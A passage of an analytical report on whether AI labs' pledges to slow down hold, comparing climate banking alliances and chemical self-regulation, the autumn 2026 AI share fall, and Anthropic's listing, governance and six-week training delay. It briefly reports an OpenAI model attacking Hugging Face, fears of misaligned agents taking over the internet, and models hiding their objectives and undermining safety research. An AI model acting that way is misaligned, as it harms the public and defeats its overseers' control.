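Sastry and colleagues examined what members did while the alliance was strong. They used the European Central Bank's confidential loan records on 331 euro-area banking groups, 34 of which had joined. Members had average assets of €446 billion, compared with €30 billion for other banks. They also had more high-emission lending to cut, since mining, which here includes coal, oil and gas, made up 1.4 per cent of their worldwide lending, compared with 0.5 per cent for the others.

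A fall in members' lending would not prove that the promise worked, because polluting companies may have wanted fewer loans from every bank. The Japan Times (2024) reported that members had cut lending to their targeted sectors by 20 per cent, but that non-members had done the same. Sastry and colleagues therefore estimated a triple difference:

(change in targeted sectors − change in other sectors, for members) − (the same difference for non-members)

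If members reduce loans to targeted sectors by 20 per cent and other loans by 5 per cent, the gap is 15 percentage points. If non-members show the same gap, the estimated effect of membership is zero. In the strictest version of the test, Sastry and colleagues compared loans from members and non-members to the same company in the same year, so that a change in the company's need for credit could not distort the result.

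They found no sign that membership reduced lending to targeted sectors, and could rule out a cut of more than 2.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Members became about 3 percentage points more likely to start lending to a new company in a targeted sector. They did not charge those sectors noticeably more, and their financing of renewable power did not grow faster after they joined.

Many banks said they would rather persuade polluting clients to change than abandon them. Sastry and colleagues also tested whether clients changed, and found that companies that borrowed mainly from members were no more likely than others to set climate targets. Among 844 companies with verified emissions data, those borrowing from members did not reduce their emissions significantly more than others. The member banks' ratings for environmental and social conduct, which many investors use, rose by more than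 half a grade after they joined.

The loan records end in 2023, and most of the targets were for 2030, so members could have made their cuts later. UNEP FI had earlier called accusations of broken promises premature for this reason. *Walking the Talk* (2025), which surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries, also provides some contrary evidence. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives reported greener lending practices, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. But greener banks may simply be more likely to sign. The European study is stronger evidence on whether promises change behaviour, because it followed the same banks before and after they joined and used loan records instead of the banks' own descriptions.

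### What the banks kept

Banks that left the alliance could keep their own targets. Trellis found in September 2025 that every departing bank except Wells Fargo still appeared to have a net-zero pledge. Wells Fargo had abandoned its 2030 and 2050 goals in February 2025.

Brochard, Diaz Puerto and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Banking Transition 2025*, compared the published climate policies of 26 large banks with those of a year earlier and found that 95 per cent of the scores had not changed. Among the 21 banks that had sectoral targets in 2024, the average number of sectors covered rose from 5.9 to 6.5. Morgan Stanley, which had left the alliance, added six targets. But some banks had replaced "commitment" with "ambition", or allowed exceptions to their fossil fuel policies without explaining how they would grant them. The scores were also low. On average the banks met 18 per cent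 of the criteria, and in the part on policies for reaching the targets, the larger 2025 sample of 36 banks met 5 per cent.

That comparison used documents published before 18 July 2025, so it could not show the effect of the closure. Later reports are less reassuring. ShareAction, a campaign group cited by Argus Media (2026), said that NatWest had removed some of its bans on financing oil and gas producers, and that HSBC and Santander had weakened commitments to move money away from polluting clients. According to a report quoted by Common Dreams in 2026, the closure "freed banks to further unwind from climate targets". Todd Cort of the Yale School of Management calls the likely result "zombie targets", which banks formally keep although nobody is working towards them.

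The alliance disappeared, but most of the promises survived in a weaker form. Membership had changed lending in Europe so little that there was not much change to reverse. The main loss was probably the common rules, which gave members shared deadlines and required them to report to an outside body. Members were also about to include bonds and shares in their targets. Bonds and shares account for 61 per cent of American banks' financing for fossil fuel expansion, according to a Sierra Club study that Brochard and colleagues cite.

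### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had tried something similar three decades earlier. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and Americans came to distrust every chemical company, including those with good records. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, which required members to adopt more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own pollution goals and assessed their own progress. One board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

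In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme using ten years of official data on toxic releases from 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's releases with those expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

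Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out. They also reduced their pollution more slowly afterwards, although the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. They argue that membership made careless companies look careful and so relieved them of outside pressure.

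By contrast, American nuclear power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the government regulator could act on its findings. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. The chemical industry moved some way in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

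### How far the comparison with AI holds

Banks and frontier labs both have rivals who may not match their restraint, but a pause pledge requires much more of a lab than the banks' promise required of them. Mining was a tiny part of members' lending, yet they cut it no more than other banks did. A frontier lab that pauses is holding back the product it exists to make. If anything, the banking case makes AI promises look less secure.

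Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a broken promise in AI than in banking. Regulators record loans in euros and emissions in tonnes, and economists could estimate the effect of alliance membership by comparing hundreds of banks. AI has no comparable register and few developers to compare, and those developers can withhold the most important evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's findings. Outsiders can also hardly see whether a company has halted training.

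The small number of developers may also help, because a large member of a small group can gain enough from the group's good reputation to bear more than its share of the burden, even if others contribute little. But each departure also does more damage in a small group. The banking alliance lasted nine months after its six biggest American banks had left, while a pact among frontier labs might not survive losing one leading lab.

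Antitrust law has so far been a smaller problem for AI companies than for the banks, because the AI companies made their main joint commitments at the request of governments and set their own risk thresholds. An agreement among rivals to slow down would be more open to an antitrust challenge, because it would limit what they produce, which is close to what American politicians accused the banks of doing. The companies would probably want explicit legal permission first. Even a weak antitrust case might scare off a company that already had doubts about the agreement.

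AI companies do have one reason for restraint that the banks lacked. Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular loan, so no bank had to fear that a competitor's lending would suddenly disgrace the whole industry. An accident with an AI model could disgrace every frontier lab, as Bhopal did chemical companies. King and Lenox's results suggest that such a fear is enough to make companies set up a joint programme, but not to make them follow it.

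## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their safety promises while money was still plentiful. In autumn 2026 it became harder to raise. Between 6 October and 20 November the Nasdaq index lost about 17 per cent, and companies that wanted to build data centres struggled to find buyers for their shares. The shock over DeepSeek's cheap model in January 2025 had changed no major spending plan, so this was the first long test of investors' belief in the AI boom.

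### From delayed listings to the December relapse

Financing problems appeared before share prices peaked. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had planned to list its shares in September to help pay for a data centre in Ohio that would be the largest in the world. It wanted a valuation of at least $50 billion, although it had never operated a data centre. According to Bu Shuqing's *Financing for the World's Largest Data Centre Hits Trouble*, a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, the banks couldn't find enough buyers at that price, and SB Energy postponed the listing to October. Nvidia had planned to support the project with up to $250 billion. After investors questioned how much Nvidia could lose, the company offered a guarantee of $105 billion against a fall in the value of the project's assets.

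OpenAI is due to rent the whole Ohio site, and SB Energy expects to receive $439 billion over about 20 years from 2028, or roughly $22 billion a year. That rent would take more than two fifths of OpenAI's revenue at its November 2026 rate of about $50 billion a year, so the contract is worth its stated value only if OpenAI keeps growing.

The Nasdaq still reached a record on 6 October. Around then Firmus, an Australian company that rents out AI chips, and AirTrunk, a data-centre operator in Singapore, delayed or withdrew their listings. Later that month The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that SB Energy might wait until the following year to list. According to Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*, investors first moved from small cloud companies into chip makers, then into giants such as Amazon and Alphabet, which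 seemed safer, and eventually sold those too.

The worst day was 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell 9 per cent that day and its rival AMD fell 17 per cent. By 20 November, the end of the week in which Anthropic listed its shares, the Nasdaq had lost its entire gain for the year, which was 18.7 per cent in October.

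| Date | Nasdaq | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | About 27,600 | – |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 12% |
| 20 November | About 22,800 | 17% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12% |

The two rounded levels are calculated from the reported percentages. They show that the index had partly recovered before it fell again on 4 December, and that it ended that day about 6 per cent above its level two weeks earlier.

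Part of the December fall was specific to Nvidia, which lost 7.8 per cent. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) linked this to news that the company would probably file its quarterly report late. Bad news about OpenAI had wider implications. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20 per cent below its internal target, which must therefore have been a little over $60 billion a year. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. But more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), so investors were selling AI companies rather than the whole market.

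### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America surveys professional investors every month. It carried out the November survey between the 6th and the 12th, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026), so the investors responded just after the market had fallen. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that 169 investors with $461 billion under management took part.

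| Question | November answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Are companies investing too much? | 38% think so | A record |
| Will a hyperscaler announce a spending cut within six months? | 52% expect it | – |
| Should companies raise capital spending? | 16% want this | Lowest since May 2020 |
| Is an AI bubble the biggest risk? | 34% name it | 23% in October |
| Net overweight in technology shares | 12% | 37% in October |
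| Cash held | 3.6% of assets | 3.9% in October |

"Net overweight" is the share of managers who hold more technology than their benchmark, minus the share who hold less. The drop from 37 to 12 was the largest one-month fall since June 2006. It shows that many managers became more cautious, but not how much they sold.

The fund managers' worries had also moved from government debt to AI companies' debt. In September and October their most common fear was an uncontrolled rise in bond yields, which 31 to 33 per cent of them named. By November that share had fallen to 13 per cent, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 38 per cent now thought a credit crisis was most likely to start in the bonds of the largest AI cloud companies, while 30 per cent chose private lending funds.

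The managers behaved less anxiously than they talked. They still held more technology shares than their benchmarks and had reduced their cash, and only 3 per cent predicted a recession. The bank's strategists thought that the euphoria had ended but that investors were not yet frightened enough for shares to be a bargain.

### Competing explanations

The cost of borrowing best explains the order of events. In September, investors were trading an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, a data centre that Oracle is developing in New Mexico for OpenAI, at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. If we assume that the loan pays 8 per cent interest and has five years left, a buyer at 90 cents would earn about 10.7 per cent a year, and a new lender to a similar project would want about as much. By the earlier formula for what the spending has to earn, raising the required return from 8 to 10.7 per cent adds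 about 21 per cent to the yearly cost of a project that pays for itself over 20 years, but only 8 per cent for equipment that pays for itself over six. Developers of large sites have the longest projects and the least income of their own, and their listings failed first.

Other borrowers came under pressure too. The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) noted that yields jumped on some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Institutional Investor reports that even Meta's borrowing costs rose. By early December, investors could earn about 5 per cent a year on ten-year US government bonds without having to estimate what data centres would be worth a decade later.

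A second explanation is the falling price of using AI. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Token prices had fallen considerably by June, and Institutional Investor reports that investors then began to doubt whether demand was as unlimited as they had supposed. Chinese models that anyone can download were also taking customers from American labs. But Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's $14 billion public pension fund, pointed out that rents were rising even for old AI chips. Both can be true if people use far more AI at a much lower price. The owners of computing power may then do well while the labs that train the models earn little. This fits OpenAI's disappointing revenue, but it doesn't explain well why AMD's shares lost a sixth of their value in a day.

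The midterm elections seem more likely to have worsened the fall in AI shares than to have started it. Many reports attributed the fall to the elections, saying that investors feared construction delays after the Democrats won and voters backed limits on data centres. However, the Nasdaq had already been falling for a month before the vote. The day after the vote was the market's best in three months, according to the Associated Press's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), although investors may have needed a day to think about the results.

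Local opposition to data centres had already been building for months in both parties. The Democratic candidate for governor of New Mexico promised to halt new ones, and the Republican governor of Texas ordered a pause. Holtec, a nuclear power company, shelved its own stock market listing in September, mainly because of uncertainty about data-centre development, it said. Residents objected mostly to data centres' use of water and electricity and their effect on the air. They rarely mentioned the dangers of AI itself, so their opposition did little to strengthen the case for safety promises.

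Brad Conger, chief investment officer of the American investment firm Hirtle & Co., attributed the fall to excessive expectations rather than to a particular culprit. He told Institutional Investor that recovering the money would take "heroic assumptions" about revenue. His account is compatible with the others, because inflated expectations would explain why fairly ordinary setbacks did so much damage, but not why the damage came in October rather than June.

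### A broken story or a lower price

Conger also said that he did not think "a single fundamental part of the story has changed" for AI spending. If he is right, investors changed their minds without learning anything important. Tristan Cooper did the same when he sold his construction shares because others were selling. Conger said that "everyone gave up" in the week of 20 November, which sounds like a group losing a shared conviction.

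The premise is questionable, though. Token prices had fallen, lenders had marked down a large loan, and building had become harder in two states. An investor could reasonably have changed a forecast after any of these.

A fall of 17 per cent could also happen without investors giving up on the story about AI. In the earlier example of a share with uncertain growth, the price dropped 16 per cent when investors lowered their estimate of the chance of fast growth from 50 to 40 per cent. AI shares fell further than the Nasdaq, which contains many companies that have little to do with AI, but a moderate change of opinion could still account for much of the fall. O'Brien similarly expected prices to keep swinging, because he thought nobody could know when AI would produce real economic value and so nobody could have much confidence in prices.

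The survey is the best evidence on whether investors had been in a divided state, and it suggests that most professionals had not. In October, before the worst of the fall, 23 per cent of managers already called an AI bubble the biggest risk, yet managers as a group held far more technology shares than their benchmarks. They could recognise the danger and still buy, much as Henry Blodget had recommended in 1999. When prices fell, there was little sign of the revulsion that Taffler and Tuckett found after the internet crash. Betting on chip makers was still the most crowded trade in November.

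This evidence suggests that conviction weakened but did not collapse. The survey covers only professionals, who have a reputation to protect when they describe their doubts, so small investors may have felt differently.

### Doubt about AGI and doubt about returns

AI kept improving while the shares fell. On 20 November, when the Nasdaq ended the week below where it had started the year, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

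The proof is strong evidence that AI capability was still growing, but few investors were asking about that, and the proof brings in almost no money. The Associated Press described the central worry in December as whether AI could produce enough profit and productivity to justify the chips and data centres.

The evidence on revenue was mixed. Nvidia announced on 17 November that its quarterly sales had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Most of that is other companies' spending on data centres, so it shows that construction continued, but not that it will be profitable. Users' spending on AI is more informative. AI revenue at Amazon's cloud division was more than doubling annually in mid-2026, but OpenAI's revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI may have been losing customers to its rivals, in which case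 the overall market could still have been growing quickly.

Investors can doubt that AGI is coming without doubting that AI investments will pay off, and vice versa. An investor who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2035 can still refuse to pay for servers bought in 2026, because servers with a six-year life will be worn out by 2032. Another may expect AGI much sooner but think that competition will pass the benefits on to customers. Someone who considers AGI impossible can still finance a data centre for customers whose revenue already covers their costs.

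Doubts about the returns on AI spending are still connected to beliefs about when AGI will arrive. An investor who expects AGI within two years, and expects the company that builds it to keep most of the gains, should regard the spending of 2026 as a bargain. That investor can doubt the returns only by giving up one of those expectations. Some of the selling may therefore have reflected later expected dates for AGI, even among people who would have said that their view of the technology hadn't changed. It isn't possible to tell how much from share prices or from the survey results, which cover spending, debt and holdings but not when managers expect AGI.

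On balance, doubt about returns better explains the fall in AI shares. The companies with the most debt and the fewest customers suffered first, and neither Conger nor O'Brien argued that AI had stopped advancing. In the terms used earlier, this was a reversal among investors that did not change the belief that AI is dangerous.

### Spending plans at the start of December

In mid-November a slim majority of the fund managers expected one of the largest cloud companies to cut spending, but none had yet done so. Neither Xinhua nor The Straits Times listed such a cut among the causes of the 4 December fall, though it would have been the obvious one to mention. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had therefore probably kept to their July plans to spend roughly $735 billion to $760 billion for the year.

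Some large companies had become slightly more cautious. Nvidia had halved its planned shareholding in SB Energy to $1.5 billion and reduced its guarantee. The site that published Bu's summary had reported on 11 September that SpaceX was slowing the expansion of its AI data centres to make them more reliable. Both decisions came before the Nasdaq's peak, so falling share prices did not cause them.

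Two months is too short for plans of this size to change. Most of the money for 2026 was already committed, and the largest companies usually announce their budgets for the year around the start of February. In the Railway Mania, too, construction kept growing after share prices began to fall.

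## Anthropic's share listing and its promises to slow down

Anthropic first sold shares to the public during the fall in AI share prices in autumn 2026. It filed its prospectus on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Within five weeks, Anthropic had to convince investors that it would grow fast and the public that it was willing to slow down.

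### What investors learned about the danger

Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that prospectuses took their modern form after the railway manias. The 69,800 words on risks make up about 30 per cent of Anthropic's filing. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Meta's list of risks ran to 15,600 words when the company first sold shares.

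Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports more specific warnings. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) adds a warning that the models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

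These passages are weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than they appear. American law requires a company to disclose what could hurt its shareholders, and investors cannot easily sue over a danger the company disclosed. Anthropic listed its own public warnings about AI as a risk, because opponents might use them in court. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company had played down the danger. He found only brief mentions of existential risk, and thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

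Anthropic told investors that safety could cost them money. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. It also disclosed that it might delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Mowshowitz thought the company had understated its willingness to bear such costs. On his reading, Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

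Anthropic's business plan relies on the process that Amodei most wants to slow. Mowshowitz describes the plan's core as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company amended its prospectus on 2 November to add that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress. Investors could read this as a warning or as very good news.

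### Whether Anthropic can afford to wait

According to the amended prospectus, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totalled about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and data centres. Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

These contracts make a pause more expensive, because the lab must keep paying while it holds back a new model. A lab can keep more freedom to stop by avoiding long contracts, but it then pays more for computing power. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which the company attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

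Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards test a safety commitment by calculating how a 90-day delay would affect the company's finances. Spread evenly over 20 years, Anthropic's spending commitments come to about $45 billion a year, or $11 billion for 90 days. The payments probably won't be even, so the true figure could be much higher. But Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and its existing models would keep earning money during a delay. It could also use any machines left idle to serve customers or run safety experiments.

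Anthropic could therefore afford a delay of several months. Falling further behind its competitors would probably worry it more than running out of money.

### Who can stop a release

Under Anthropic's safety policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. This raises the question of who could stop them if they were wrong. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure the company calls novel, with several classes of shares.

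| Who | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether development or release goes ahead | The board can replace the chief executive |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters | No vote on the Trust's directors |
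| Employees | Votes on certain limited matters | No general vote through their special shares |
| Ordinary shareholders | One vote per share | Outvoted by the founders on general matters |

The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Their power over a release is mostly indirect, since they choose the directors who could replace the chief executive. They approve a release directly only when its Risk Report relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models.

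The founders hold their 50.1 per cent through a single special share. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting them overrule the Trust if the employees agree, and expects the Trust to take control only once enough founders have left. Amodei, who makes the final decision on a model, is one of the seven founders, so he belongs to the group that can help overrule his own overseers. Because the founders would need the employees' agreement, employees could decide the outcome of a serious dispute. That might favour caution, because many lab employees have publicly worried about the pace of AI, but many of them also own shares that a long delay could make less valuable.

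Outsiders can enforce very little. Sharma explains that shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. A tenth of the company was worth $150 billion at the offer price, although the required stake would be smaller because some shares don't count. The public benefit duty is easier for shareholders to enforce, because Delaware's corporate code lets anyone with at least $2 million of a listed benefit corporation's shares sue directors who fail to weigh the competing interests. But the code leaves directors wide discretion over the outcome, and people who own no shares have no right to sue.

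Sharma, who works on international AI standards, calls the safeguards substantive but asks how a disagreement between managers, the board and the Trust would be resolved. Chakravorti, a business school dean, is less impressed. Delaware requires a benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and he complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort instead of results. He proposes a second document, called a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harm to people who are not shareholders.

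The structure gives Anthropic unusual freedom to slow down. Shareholders angry about a delay cannot vote out the board, and directors who choose caution have a legal justification for it. But the structure does not require Anthropic to slow down, and it protects whatever the founders and the Trust decide, including a decision to go faster.

### From an open letter to a delayed training run

The campaign to slow AI development began among the labs' employees, more than 1,100 of whom published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. The letter said society "may need the option to buy time" for security and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asked for preparations, so a company could support it without promising to slow down. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For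 Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

The attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model made the question more urgent, and OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in August. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for a general slowdown. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

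He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. By 2026 he believed "even an extra year or two", used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But Anthropic committed to only one step, giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments, including China's.

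This call came before the Nasdaq's peak on 6 October, so the market fall cannot have prompted it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November, proposing a federal law and listing the steps Anthropic was already taking. Some of these steps are much firmer than others.

| Step | Status on 30 November | Depends on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Begun, with METR, SecureBio and Accenture | No |
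| Pretraining of the next model delayed from November to January | Under way, and may last longer | No |
| General release of new frontier models paused until misuse filters improve | In effect | No |
| Full internal use of one frontier model delayed | Carried out during testing | No |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to build others | Planned as an experiment | No |
| 60 to 90-day wait for all frontier labs | Proposal | Yes, needs a law |
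| Government power to block training or release | Proposal | Yes, needs a law |
| Coordination with China | Proposal | Yes, needs both governments |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a finished model, but Amodei announced the training delay and the pause in releases separately. The release pause has no fixed length and ends when the company thinks its filters are good enough.

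The training delay goes further than Anthropic had led investors to expect in October, when it seemed unwilling to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to improve alignment and protect the model better against theft, and he would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

No published rule required the delay, so Anthropic is free to end it. Amodei also rejected a general pause, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not attach a test to that promise, whereas the abandoned pause pledge had at least included an attempt at one.

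OpenAI took a more conditional approach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models beyond these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a perplexity limit would be useful, but less useful than other limits, partly because developers could manipulate the measure. For example, a lab could train a model never to use the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly despite being very capable.

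### What six weeks are worth

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In it, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate comes from a model of how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In this calculation, one training run starts six weeks late, but research continues. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep improving methods in the meantime, and the next run presumably benefits from what they find. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and keeps the best one out of research each time.

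Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's latest model to study waiting periods. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | Estimate | What it postpones |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research |
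| 14-day wait for every model | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every model | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every model | About 2 months (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research |

Amodei's standard was an extra year or two. The training delay provides less than 1 per cent of a year, and even a 60-day wait provides about a third. Gould and Bostock concluded much the same about the waiting period, explaining that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

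Lifland describes his results for the waiting periods as medians of wide distributions, and thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low. Both sets of results rely on the same project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Because the project wants a much longer slowdown, it has a reason to find six weeks inadequate, though it welcomed the waiting period.

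Amodei had defended the delay in the essay itself, a day before the estimate appeared. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back, while Lifland was estimating how much time it gives everyone else, so they could both be right. If rivals keep training, Anthropic falls behind and their dangerous models still arrive on schedule.

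A six-week delay to new models might cost Anthropic a lot of money. Its revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter. If growth continued at that rate and depended entirely on new models, the delay would leave revenue at any later date about 16 per cent lower than otherwise. Based on third-quarter revenue, that is $2.7 billion a quarter. The real cost is probably much smaller, because existing models also attract customers and the company may make up some of the lost time.

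A count of days also leaves out some benefits. Six weeks of work on security could prevent the theft of a model even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley argued that the delay was only part of the sacrifice, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, its capabilities research may have slowed as well, and an estimate of the delay that assumes research continues as before would be too low.

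Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but the embedded evaluators could, because Amodei assigned them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments. A report from them on how Anthropic used the computing power between November and January would be better evidence than the announcement.

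### The charge that Anthropic is racing

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge.

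At least on Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus supports the main accusation, because Anthropic presented AI that improves AI as essential to its business. The range of signatories makes the statement less useful as a diagnosis, since people who think Anthropic is too reckless and people who think it is too alarmist can both object to its conduct.

Amodei's general answer is that Anthropic is in a "race to the top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and market pressure makes others copy them. In the November essay he denied that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also distinguished ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a model that builds its successor without human understanding. He wants the waiting period to prevent the second. This distinction makes his position consistent, but the line is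 hard to draw, and Anthropic's own warning to investors suggests that the company is getting close to it.

He also conceded that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This concession weakens the argument that Anthropic must stay at the frontier whatever the consequences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, used it to argue that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. If he is right, getting other companies to adopt them does not justify the acceleration.

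RogerDearnaley made the opposing case with a hypothetical example in which things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60 per cent if someone else does. On those figures, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The conclusion follows, but it depends on the assumption that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals. If the gap were 2 percentage points instead of 20, the same argument would justify far less. A company is also badly placed to judge how much safer it is than its rivals.

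### Regulatory capture

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large lab can afford audits and mandatory testing more easily than a new competitor can.

The details of the proposal fit the charge of regulatory capture less well. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposed using a federal law to block stricter state laws in most areas, and argued that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture regulators would normally want both protections. The waiting period would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would hold back the leader first and give followers time to catch up.

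None of this proves that the plan is disinterested. A law that made every American lab wait would be very much in Anthropic's interest, because its American competitors would have to make the sacrifice it would otherwise make voluntarily. Such a law is also the usual solution to a race in which nobody wants to slow down alone.

### Whether danger attracts capital

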